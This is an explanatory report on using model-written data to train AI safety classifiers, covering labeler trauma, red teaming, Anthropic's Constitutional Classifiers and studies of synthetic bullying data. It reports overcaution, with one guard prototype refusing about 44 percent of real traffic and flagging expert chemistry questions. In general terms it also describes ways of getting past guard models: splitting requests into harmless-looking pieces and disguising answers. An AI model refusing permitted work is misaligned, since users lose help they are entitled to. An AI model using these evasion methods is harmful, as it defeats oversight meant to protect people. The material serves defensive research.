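# Replacing human exposure to harmful content with synthetic data in safety training

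## Why people read disturbing material to make AI systems safe

Safety training teaches an AI system to recognize harmful content and refuse harmful requests. Harmful content includes graphic violence, hate speech, sexual abuse, terrorist propaganda and encouragement to suicide. The system learns these categories from examples, which people have traditionally had to find or write, read, and label as harmful or harmless. This work can damage their mental health, so developers use language models to do parts of it. A model can write a threatening message on request, for example. Text that a model writes for training or testing is called synthetic data. However, it is not obvious that a safety system trained on synthetic threats will catch real ones.

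### How a safety system learns

A guard model, or safety classifier, is a program that classifies prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. It usually runs alongside a chatbot and blocks the messages it flags. Developers build one by collecting thousands of messages, having people label each one, and adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels. According to Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, OpenAI took the idea from social media companies such as Facebook, which had already trained models to detect hate speech on their platforms.

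To teach the chatbot itself to refuse, developers usually start by having people write good answers to sample prompts, including polite refusals of the harmful ones, and training the chatbot to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the chatbot's own answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot further to give answers that the second model scores highly. This process teaches refusal only if some of the prompts are harmful, and the people comparing answers have to read the bad ones too, including those in which the chatbot complied with a harmful request.

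Suppose a company wants to test how well a guard model catches threats of violence. The model should flag "Come near this house again and I'll kill you" but not "this heat is going to kill me." The company uses a gold test set of 1,000 real messages that were kept out of training and whose labels people have carefully checked. Of these, 100 are threats. The model flags 90 of the threats, so it catches 90 percent. It also flags 18 of the 900 harmless messages, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, is 2 percent. At that rate, a service that carries a million harmless messages a day would wrongly block 20,000 of them.

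If someone rewrites the 100 threats with misspellings and slang, or as lines from a play, and the guard model then catches only 55, the model lacks robustness. Robustness is a classifier's ability to stay accurate on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs an attacker has designed to fool it. A guard model can do very well on familiar examples and still lack robustness.

People are exposed to harmful material at four points in this process. First, they have to supply examples, by copying them from the internet or writing them. Second, they have to label the examples. Third, they have to attack the system, which the industry calls red teaming. They try to make a chatbot produce harmful output, or to get harmful input past a guard model, to find weaknesses before others do. Fourth, they have to check the results by rereading a sample of the labels, settling disputed cases, assembling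 the gold test set and looking at what the finished system let through.

One person often does several of these jobs. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who worked in data labeling, red teaming or content moderation, which means reviewing users' posts to decide whether they break a platform's rules. Twenty-five of them did more than one of these jobs, and four of the nine red teamers did all three.

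### OpenAI's contract with Sama

TIME uncovered the best-known case of this labor. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. OpenAI wanted labels for a detector of toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT and also used to help clean the training data for such models. TIME's reporter, Perrigo, interviewed four of the Kenyan workers and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

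The three contracts were together worth about $200,000. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Much of the text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet, and some of it described child sexual abuse, torture, murder and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI supplied the examples, Sama's junior staff labeled them, and more senior "quality analysts" checked the labels.

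OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the quality analysts up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

The workers and Sama also disagree about the daily load. Three workers said that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A labeler would have had two to four minutes for each passage by the workers' figures and nearly eight by Sama's. All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading an account of a sexual act in front of a child. They called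 the counseling rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could opt out without penalty.

Labelers also had to make hard judgments about what they read. In March 2022, a labeler read an erotic story that began with a rape and in which the victim's consent later became ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, and the document containing her question shows no reply. Such cases come up wherever someone has to apply a written rule and answer yes or no, and they would be no easier for a model.

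The work stopped eight months early, and there are two explanations. In February 2022, Sama had started a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, and delivered a batch of 1,400. According to a billing document, some fell under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama says that OpenAI added instructions referring to illegal categories after the project began, and that it canceled all its work for OpenAI once its staff raised concerns. OpenAI says that it never wanted such images, that there was a miscommunication, and that it did not open the files. Four employees said that managers instead attributed the cancellation to a February 14 TIME story about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after the story appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. The two explanations are compatible,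 and the documents that TIME describes don't show how much each reason mattered.

When the work ended, the workers no longer had to read the material, but most moved to other projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. When managers explained that they no longer wanted to expose staff to such material, one worker recalled answering that the work was a way to provide for their families. Giving distressing work to a model would likewise take away the workers' wages. Workers still face this conflict between avoiding harm and keeping their income. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported another large round of redundancies that April.

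### What surveys have measured

Four interviews cannot show how common such harm is. Most of the measurements come from content moderators, whose work resembles safety labeling, but who see images and video as well as text and often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found that only a few very recent studies had tried to measure reviewers' well-being, with little agreement on what to measure. By then, companies had already paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

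In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80 percent of its moderating staff. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress, 24.4 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and a third reached a score that clinicians associate with depression. An earlier anonymous online survey, which they set out to replicate, had found higher rates of 34.6 and 47.6 percent, respectively. Some of the gap may exist because people harmed by the job have more reason to answer an open online survey. The company's moderators also saw distressing content comparatively rarely, with "less than once a month" the most common answer. But half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said that their well-being had improved.

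Heavier exposure is associated with worse mental health scores. For *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Of these, 48.5 percent scored above the usual cut-off for depression and 25.9 percent above the cut-off for PTSD. The PTSD figure rises to 47.8 percent among the 90 people who reported an event that meets the diagnostic definition of trauma, so it helps to check which figure a news story uses.

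However, people who pass the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire may not be diagnosed with it in an interview. The same researchers also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people in technical support and ordinary data labeling, who had no reason to expect disturbing content. Five of the 19 moderators passed the cut-off on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers found PTSD in only one of the 19. The interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as more severe than the comparison group's, but the averages were 4.9 and 0.04 on a scale that runs to 80, so a typical moderator was far from clinical PTSD. The finding on depression looks more solid. The moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though with only 19 of them, the true ratio could easily be a good deal smaller or larger.

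The harm to workers probably depends on both how much disturbing material they see and how their employer runs the job. Spence and DeMarco found more distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms that come from witnessing other people's suffering) among moderators who saw distressing content every day than among those who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours per day did not predict symptoms in their international sample, while negative habits of thought, stress and avoidant coping did. They conclude that exposure alone does not account for the risk. But their analysis may underestimate the effect of exposure, because it included both hours of viewing and distress from intrusive memories of the content. If viewing causes harm through those memories, including that distress in the analysis would hide the effect of hours. Reducing the number of disturbing passages should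 help workers, but less so if their employer keeps the quotas and neglects counseling.

These surveys also cannot prove that the work caused the symptoms. None assessed people before they took the job, and the samples do not include people who left because of it.

Kenyan courts have meanwhile been considering who is responsible. Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have brought two cases against Meta, Facebook's parent company, and its contractors, one by Daniel Motaung and one by a group of more than 180. The allegations include human trafficking and unfair dismissal. Some of the group said they reviewed horrific content eight hours a day for $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but lost that argument on appeal in September 2024, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource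 Centre's history of the group's case. The judge postponed rulings in both cases that were due on February 12, 2026, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

In late April, the news site allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favor of 187 former moderators, according to a summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). This is a single report, and the dispute has continued since. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November a human rights organization called The Oversight Lab was still demanding compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies, and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

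### Why red teaming is a different strain

Unlike labelers, who read what others have written, red teamers have to think up disturbing material themselves. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks the task into steps. The tester takes on the persona of an adversary, such as a harasser or a sex trafficker, invents a plan by which that person might misuse the system, and then judges how harmful the output is. As one red teamer put it, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Before taking on a persona, the tester may have to spend time reading real extremists' writings to learn how they talk.

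The worry is more about guilt than shock. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the distress people feel when they do, or fail to prevent, something that violates their own moral code. Among the workers Zhang and colleagues studied, moral injury came from attacking models as well as from viewing content, and the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One participant described reading white supremacist blogs to learn the language and bring it back to the team.

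Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red teaming "interactional labor" and argue that taking part in something harmful affects people differently from watching it. Most of their evidence comes from other settings. Studies of American veterans found more PTSD symptoms among those who had killed, even after accounting for how much violence they had seen. A virtual reality experiment is closer to red teaming. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner and showed signs of stress even though they knew it was not real. Those who could only exchange text with the learner had a weaker stress response. So knowing that the other party is a machine does not seem to protect people fully. But brief stress during an experiment is very different from a lasting disorder, and most red teamers are surely not in the position of a soldier who has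 killed.

There is little direct evidence on red teamers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nine and interviewed seven, all in the summer of 2023. Across all 67 people in the survey, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, but the red teamers typically spent about 15 hours a week with the material, while most of the sample spent 30 to 40. Gillespie and colleagues say there is little empirical research on the psychological effects, and both they and Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on Zhang's study for findings on red teamers. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is a co-author of all three papers. However, when Anthropic measured the well-being of people it had hired for red teaming, they felt positively about the tasks. The work seems to strain some red teamers, though apparently nobody knows how many.

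Some of the red teamers interviewed worked from a prepared list of attack prompts, and one found it a relief to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." This suggests a remedy, since a language model could write such a list. It might also label the answers, invent the next round of attacks, or check the labels for mistakes. Which of these four jobs can a model take over, and how many more threats would then get through, or how many more harmless messages would be blocked, than when people did the work?

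## Generating harmful examples from written rules

Of the four jobs, supplying examples looks like the easiest to give to a model. Language models learn from internet text, some of it abusive, and can write more abusive text on request. Researchers were already using them this way before ChatGPT. For *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They gave it example sentences about a group and had it write similar ones. For part of the dataset, they also used a hate speech classifier to steer GPT-3 toward statements that the classifier got wrong. People who read a difficult sample labeled 94.5 percent of the toxic statements as hate speech. Further training on the data made a classifier better at judging human-written text.

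But GPT-3 was continuing a list, so somebody first had to collect hateful sentences about each group. Newer pipelines start from a written rule instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-known one, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From a rule to a classifier

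Suppose a school runs a chatbot for its students and wants a guard model to block requests for messages that mock another person's appearance.

The school begins by writing a constitution, a list of rules for what content is permitted and what is restricted. The restricted side has one entry, "writing a message that mocks a particular person's looks." The permitted side is longer and might include describing someone's looks neutrally, writing a joke for a friend who will enjoy it, explaining how to deal with bullying, and helping with homework. Anthropic's chemical weapons constitution also has restricted and permitted entries. The restricted ones cover acquiring, producing and delivering the chemicals on an international treaty's strictest list. The permitted ones include the chemistry of cooking, gardening advice, and even creating a fake ID, which is harmful but not something this classifier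 is supposed to catch.

Next, a model writes queries for each rule and then responses to each query. For the restricted rule, it might write the query "Write a text making fun of Sam's new haircut" and the response "Nice haircut, Sam. Did you lose a bet?" It also writes a harmless response to the same query, perhaps suggesting that the user ask Sam where he got it done. With this method, nobody has to read a passage to label it, as Sama's workers did, because the developer chooses the label first and has a model write text to match.

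An ordinary chatbot is a poor choice for generating harmful examples, because its developer has trained it to refuse. If the school asked for the haircut joke, the chatbot might reply that it would rather not make fun of Sam. The school would lose an example, and the pipeline might also label the reply "harmful," since that was the label it had requested, which would teach the guard model to flag polite refusals. Refusals would probably also be most common for the worst material, leaving a training set full of mild cases. Sharma and colleagues therefore used a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse. Companies have good reason to keep such models private, so an outside developer may find this step the hardest to copy.

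Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic, so another model filters the refusals out of the generated text. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial, although they say they did not test all their practical advice in controlled experiments.

Models then create variations of the remaining examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards. The haircut request might be translated into Spanish, reworded as "need something brutal about Sam's hair," or written into a scene from a play. Each version keeps the original's label. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when the researchers used more kinds of variation, more training data, or larger classifiers.

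The developer also adds ordinary, harmless queries and answers. Anthropic got these from outside contractors and did not use its customers' conversations. The prototype's training data also included attacks that a model had invented.

Anthropic trained two classifiers on the result. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the chatbot's response as it is written, so the system can cut off a harmful answer partway. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the whole response will turn out to be harmful. Each training response is labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Training adds up the errors of all the estimates against that label, plus a weighted term for how well the model still predicts the next token, which guards against overfitting. In the example, the estimate should stay fairly low after "Nice haircut, Sam" and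 jump after "Did you lose a bet?" Because the system cannot take back a decision to stop, the error calculation gradually shifts during training from using the current estimate to using the highest estimate so far.

Classifiers did best when the researchers built them from a model with no chatbot training. A model that has already learned to avoid all talk of explosives, for example, probably carries that standard of harm into its classifications, where it may conflict with the constitution.

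### Why harmless examples help to catch attacks

A student might write, "My brother and I always tease each other. Write a birthday card joking about his new haircut," and the chatbot could answer with the same joke. This exchange is a hard negative, a harmless example that resembles a harmful one. If the school trained its guard model only on cruel haircut jokes and ordinary homework questions, the model could classify every training example correctly by flagging the word "haircut."

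Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the harmless examples written from the permitted rules, keeping the pool of ordinary harmless text in both cases. Including the rule-based examples improved robustness by more than 40 percent, probably because they allowed a lower threshold, the score above which the system blocks a message. Developers set the threshold to keep the false positive rate below some limit. If a classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the threshold must be high to stay within that limit, and many attacks score below it. Better harmless examples teach the classifier to give innocent questions lower scores, so developers can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

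Hard negatives can also be too close to harmful text. In preliminary experiments for an improved version, the model that invented attacks produced "benign" examples so close to the restricted categories that they made the training data noisier, and the researchers left that model's output out. A useful hard negative resembles harmful text but is clearly harmless, and writing one requires a clear rule. The researchers also found that they could add topics a classifier had wrongly blocked to the permitted rules, generate more examples and train again. People still have to notice the mistakes, but the text they have to read is harmless.

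### How well the first system held up

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic set ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. Another model graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of one from a helpful-only model.

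The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report had answers to more than five. Willison, a software developer who covered the result on his weblog, was disappointed that Anthropic had focused only on a single universal jailbreak, since an attack that works on some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable answers about almost all of them. That argument is fair for weapons but would not hold for every kind of harm.

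The bigger problem with the test is that the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. At that rate, a service with a million harmless messages a day would refuse several hundred thousand of them. A guard model that blocks nearly half of its traffic will stop many attacks wherever its training data came from, so the bounty is weak evidence of how well synthetic examples work at a setting a company could use.

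The improved version was much more practical. Anthropic wrote more rules describing permitted content, generated more data with more variation, reset the thresholds, and built the classifiers from a smaller and cheaper model. This time it ran an automated test with 5,681 attempts to get information about chemical weapons, disguised in ways that were kept out of the training data. Claude blocked 14 percent of them on its own and 95 percent with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and they added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

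Those refusals would affect a chemist far more often than a typical user. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one standard exam, but 26 percent in a set written to challenge experts. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the mistakes are probably due in part to small models' limited ability in difficult chemistry.

The harmless conversations in this test came from real users, but the researchers assembled the attacks in advance from published techniques, text transformations and new methods found by Anthropic's internal red teaming. Models judged whether the attacks had worked. The 95 percent figure therefore applies only to a fixed set of attacks, whereas a determined person can keep adapting to whatever the system blocks. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bug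 bounty on the first-generation system. It was probably found in the public challenge that ran until February 10, 2025, because the earlier program had produced none.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the older design again with thresholds that let almost all ordinary traffic through. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight new target questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. The classifiers, the questions and the guarded model had all changed since the first bounty, but the result still suggests that much of the prototype's success came from refusing so many requests.

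The older output classifier was given only the response. In the school's case, it would get "Nice haircut. Did you lose a bet?" with nothing to show whether the joke was for Sam or for the brother. Attackers exploited this weakness by getting the model to disguise its answers so that they looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the question. They also split requests into harmless-looking pieces. In response, Anthropic used a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt.

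This takes more compute, so the next version put a lightweight classifier in front, which passes only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive one. In the final version, the lightweight classifier is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. Attackers tried to break each version, and the researchers counted a break as serious when one attack got usable answers to more than five of the eight questions.

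| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and response read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier in front | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Its classifiers ran in the background on real traffic for a month and flagged 0.05 percent of messages, so they would have wrongly blocked at most 500 in a million.

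The final version had only one break in 198,000 attempts. This is a good record, but it may be partly luck, since the older design's rate would have produced between three and four. The difference from the version before it could easily be chance. The final version also may not have faced the most capable attackers. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for it, but nobody there found one for the version with a lightweight classifier in front either, and experts outside the program later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

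The successor's results also add less to the case for synthetic data than they appear to. Anthropic generated the training examples from a constitution in the same way as before, and most of the improvement came from showing the classifier more of the conversation and using the guarded model's internal signals. The rule-written examples were evidently good enough to support a much better system, but Cunningham and colleagues list training data that looks more like real traffic among possible further improvements.

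### Checking the labels, the realism and the variety

Because the pipeline assigns the label before the model writes the text, an example is mislabeled whenever the text doesn't match. Suppose the school requests a cruel joke that is hard to recognize as cruel, and the model writes one that is merely affectionate. The joke still enters the training set labeled as harmful. Anthropic's filter checks for refusals and would not necessarily catch this error.

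*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) added a debate to deal with such mistakes. The system trains a classifier only on synthetic examples, starting from a task description and a few unlabeled samples. A model first lists ways cases can differ, such as who is speaking or how direct the wording is, and then writes borderline cases across that range. For each case, an "advocate" model argues that the intended label is right and never changes its position. Two "judge" models assess the case and the argument over up to two rounds. If both end up agreeing with the label, the case goes into the training set. Otherwise the generator uses their objections to rewrite the case, and the system drops it if it keeps failing.

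In one recorded debate, the text explained how an ingredient in flu vaccines works, and the intended label was "no health advice." One judge first called it health advice, then changed its answer after reading the others' point that the text did not recommend doing anything. The new answer was correct, but a judge that gives in to a persistent advocate could also give in to one that is wrong. The same model, GPT-5-mini, played every role, so the judges may also miss the generator's mistakes.

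With 1,000 training examples per task, classifiers trained on examples checked by debate reached 85 percent accuracy on test cases from human-labeled data, where guessing would get about half right. Without any checking, they reached 58 percent. Having a single model criticize and revise its own examples did not help, and accuracy was 53 percent. A generator is most likely to produce examples that don't fit their intended labels when the cases are borderline, so an unchecked pipeline that concentrates on those cases may be teaching the classifier mostly noise.

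Mazza and Levi also tested on synthetic cases with human-verified labels, where the debate-trained classifier scored 99 percent. A developer with only synthetic test cases would have thought the problem almost solved, even though the classifier got about one in seven of the other cases wrong.

A correctly labeled example can still sound nothing like a real user. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) addressed this problem in *Fence* at JPMorgan Chase, where they needed to keep a chatbot on topic and protect a search tool from prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions). One model writes examples. Another sees a real query next to a synthetic one, guesses which is which, and explains its guess. A third uses the explanations to rewrite the first model's instructions, and the cycle repeats until the changes stop helping.

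They compared this with generating everything in one pass, and tested both on real queries that people had labeled. They measured macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, and weights the harmful and harmless classes equally. Compared with one-pass generation, the full process raised macro F1 from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection and from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic queries. The off-topic test had 154 acceptable queries and 46 unacceptable ones, and a classifier that accepted everything would score about 0.44, so one-pass generation had taught the classifier almost nothing about the task. The full process did improve on that, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the test had so few unacceptable queries.

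Every harmful query in the bank's training sets was synthetic. When Lakara and colleagues let the system rewrite the guessing model's instructions too, that model started looking for harmful content, an easy way to spot the synthetic query, so they had to keep its instructions fixed. A guard model could learn the opposite shortcut and flag signs of machine writing instead of harm.

Using many generators reduces the influence of any single model's habits. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, used 74 open-source models to write training data for a guard model that protects AI agents, which are systems that can run code and use other software. Each generator received definitions of 185 kinds of attack or harmful output and wrote pairs of examples, one risky and one hard negative with similar wording. A separate model labeled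 every example without relying on the generator's label, and the pipeline discarded those whose two labels differed. The remaining examples were translated into 132 other languages, and a stronger model then checked them all again. Having many generators also helped because some failed to produce valid risky examples for some definitions.

The largest resulting model scored an F1 of 96.95 percent on user queries in the team's own benchmark and 91.29 percent on 3,435 queries adapted from other researchers' datasets. The published figures imply a sharper change in the share of harmless queries it wrongly flagged, which rose from about 4 percent to about a third. Those outside queries come from collections of attacks, so even the harmless ones probably look suspicious, and ordinary users would see far fewer false alarms. The model was still much worse at separating harmful from harmless queries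 in hard cases that its own team had not generated. Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the output of a single generator, so it is unclear how much the other 73 contributed.

### Whether weapons rules carry over to abuse

Anthropic's results are the strongest evidence that a developer can replace human-written harmful examples with rules and a model, but they concern weapons, where the harm lies in technical content. Translating or paraphrasing a set of instructions leaves it just as dangerous, so doing so doesn't change its label. The researchers could check this automatically by comparing a helpful-only model's answers to the original and altered questions.

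Paraphrasing and translation work less well for the haircut joke. A paraphrase can make a cruel message friendly, and a translation can lose the insult or add one. The label may also depend on facts outside the text, such as whether Sam has asked people to stop. Generating more examples would not solve this, because the generator has to invent the context, and the finished guard model may never receive the real context.

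Rules about abuse are also harder to write. The chemical weapons constitution can refer to a treaty's list of substances, but there is no such list of cruel remarks. Sama's labeler who asked OpenAI whether an ambiguous story counted as sexual violence faced the same difficulty. If the people who write a rule cannot agree on such cases, thousands of generated examples will reflect however the generator happens to treat them.

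Slang is also difficult because a model can write only the coded insults it learned in training, and the groups that use them keep inventing new ones. One of the red teamers Zhang and colleagues interviewed read white supremacist blogs to keep up with new terms. A developer can add a term to a constitution in minutes, but only after someone has come across it.

The measure of success would also have to change for abuse. Someone building a weapon needs many correct answers, so an attack that gets five out of ten may be of limited use. But a single threatening message can do harm, so Willison's partial jailbreak would count as a full one.

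The method may still work for abuse. *ToxiGen* dealt with subtle hate speech, and its synthetic statements improved a classifier's performance on human-written text, although people had supplied the examples that GPT-3 imitated. Later pipelines have mostly been tested on other subjects. Mazza and Levi's tasks covered customer service rules, planning instructions and health advice, and Fence's tasks came from a bank. Ant Group's system deliberately excludes pornography, violence and drugs. Its developers later added a classifier for hate speech, violence, sexual content and self-harm, which came within a point of the best competing model, but they trained it on data about those subjects from a separate project. To find out whether written rules are enough, someone would have to train a guard model on abuse generated from such rules and test it on real messages.

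People also carried out the final attacks. They discovered that splitting up a request or disguising the answer could defeat the older design, so Anthropic changed it. In these programs they were trying to extract technical answers, and the first program's ten questions had been chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. Testing a guard model for abuse in the same way would require people to spend thousands of hours thinking up threats and insults that it might miss.

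## Classifiers trained on synthetic text compared with classifiers trained on human text

Several research teams have trained classifiers on model-written bullying or hate speech, then tested them on human-written messages. Few started from a written constitution, but their experiments are the closest available test of whether synthetic abuse can replace human examples. The results range from a small loss of accuracy to classifiers that would be worse than having none. Much of this variation comes from how each team set up its comparison.

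### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a school's staff have read and labeled 1,000 old chat messages, some of them bullying, and the school wants to know how much of that reading a model could have spared them. With full replacement, a model writes and labels 1,000 new messages, and the staff read nothing. With mixing, the school keeps 500 of the labeled messages and adds 500 synthetic ones, so the staff do half the reading. With machine labels, the school keeps all 1,000 real messages, but a model labels each one as bullying or not.

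To compare any of these with the original data, the school should train the same kind of classifier on the same number of messages each time and test it on real messages kept out of training. Synthetic test messages can be much too easy, as they were for Mazza and Levi's classifier. If the synthetic set grew to 10,000 messages, the school would instead be testing whether quantity can make up for quality, which is also worth knowing because synthetic text is cheap to produce.

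The school should compare the classifier trained on a mix of human and synthetic text with two others. One, trained on the 500 human messages alone, would show whether the synthetic text helped at all. The other, trained on all 1,000 human messages, would show whether the synthetic text helped as much as the human text it replaced.

The school also has to know what a useless classifier would score, such as a program that always answers "harmless."

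### Bullying on WhatsApp

Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, came closest to this design. They were working with a company that wants to detect bullying on children's phones, so they needed a classifier small enough to run on a phone. Real training data is hard to get because much bullying happens in closed groups and parents would have to consent to its collection.

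The researchers used an existing set of WhatsApp chats in which groups of about ten students acted out bullying. Each student played a bully, the victim, or a supporter of one side, and each chat began from one of four situations. In one, a shy boy who loves ballet invites the class to his show. The English version has 2,192 messages, of which experts labeled 664 (30.3 percent) as harmful. The researchers trained on 1,314 messages, used 439 to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 439.

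Every classifier was BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Kazemi and colleagues first trained it on the human messages, then on conversations written by GPT-4o, Meta's Llama or xAI's Grok. The prompt specified the same four situations, similar roles, and at least 100 messages with profanity. Finally, they had each model relabel the human messages, one at a time and without the human labels, and trained BERT on the result. Because training on so little data is noisy, they repeated it at least 45 times for each setup and averaged the results.

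| Training data | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Share of the human data's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "harmless") | 69.7% | 0.41 | 0% |
| Human messages, human labels | 81.5% | 0.77 | 100% |
| Human messages, Llama's labels | 79.1% | 0.74 | 80% |
| Llama's messages, double the amount | 75.8% | 0.67 | 52% |
| GPT-4o's messages, double the amount | 70.4% | 0.45 | 6% |
| Grok's messages, double the amount | 54.2% | 0.54 | Below zero |

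Of the 439 test messages, 306 are harmless, so a program that always answers "harmless" scores 69.7 percent. A classifier trained on human data scores 81.5 percent, 11.8 points above that baseline. One trained on Llama's conversations scores 75.8 percent, which the paper's summary describes as close, but its gain of 6.1 points is about half as large, even with twice as many training messages. Training on human messages labeled by Llama adds 9.4 points, about four fifths of the gain from human data, and training on GPT-4o's conversations adds almost nothing.

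Llama's results look better on macro F1, which gives the harmful and harmless classes equal weight. By that measure, its conversations recover about 70 percent of the gain and its labels about 90 percent. Macro F1 also shows that the two weakest classifiers failed in opposite ways. The one trained on GPT-4o's text labeled nearly every message harmless. Its two scores imply that it caught only about one harmful message in 20, so on a child's phone it would miss nearly all the bullying. The one trained on Grok's text probably flagged more than half of all messages, which would send parents constant false alarms.

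In the same experiment, training on a Llama set the same size as the full human set gave 73.4 percent accuracy, about the same as training on a fifth of the human data (about 350 messages), which gave 73.7 percent. Doubling the Llama set helped, but accuracy stayed below the 79.4 percent reached with half the human data. Doubling the GPT-4o set barely changed accuracy.

One reason may be that the synthetic text lacks variety. The classifiers often got more than 90 percent of synthetic validation messages right but less than 83 percent of human ones, so the synthetic messages were probably more alike. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) found a similar problem in models trained to rewrite toxic text politely, which did up to 30 percent worse with synthetic training data.

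When the researchers used the large models directly as classifiers, GPT-4o was the most accurate at 83.1 percent, ahead of Llama at 80.4 percent and BERT trained on human data, but the conversations it generated were nearly useless for training. This may be because a model that has learned to avoid abusive language can still recognize it but writes milder bullying than children do, though Kazemi and colleagues did not test this explanation. GPT-4o's labels also matched the human labels better than Llama's did but trained a slightly worse classifier. That difference comes to about five test messages and could be chance.

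The same caution applies to the 2.4-point gap between human and machine labels, which amounts to about 11 messages. Repeating the training averages out random variation between runs, but not the chance effects of which messages were in the test set, because every run used the same 439.

Both kinds of training data also had advantages in this test that a developer might not have. The human training messages came from the same role-play as the test messages, and the generators were told which situations the test would cover. Because the students were acting, real bullying may differ from both the human and the synthetic messages.

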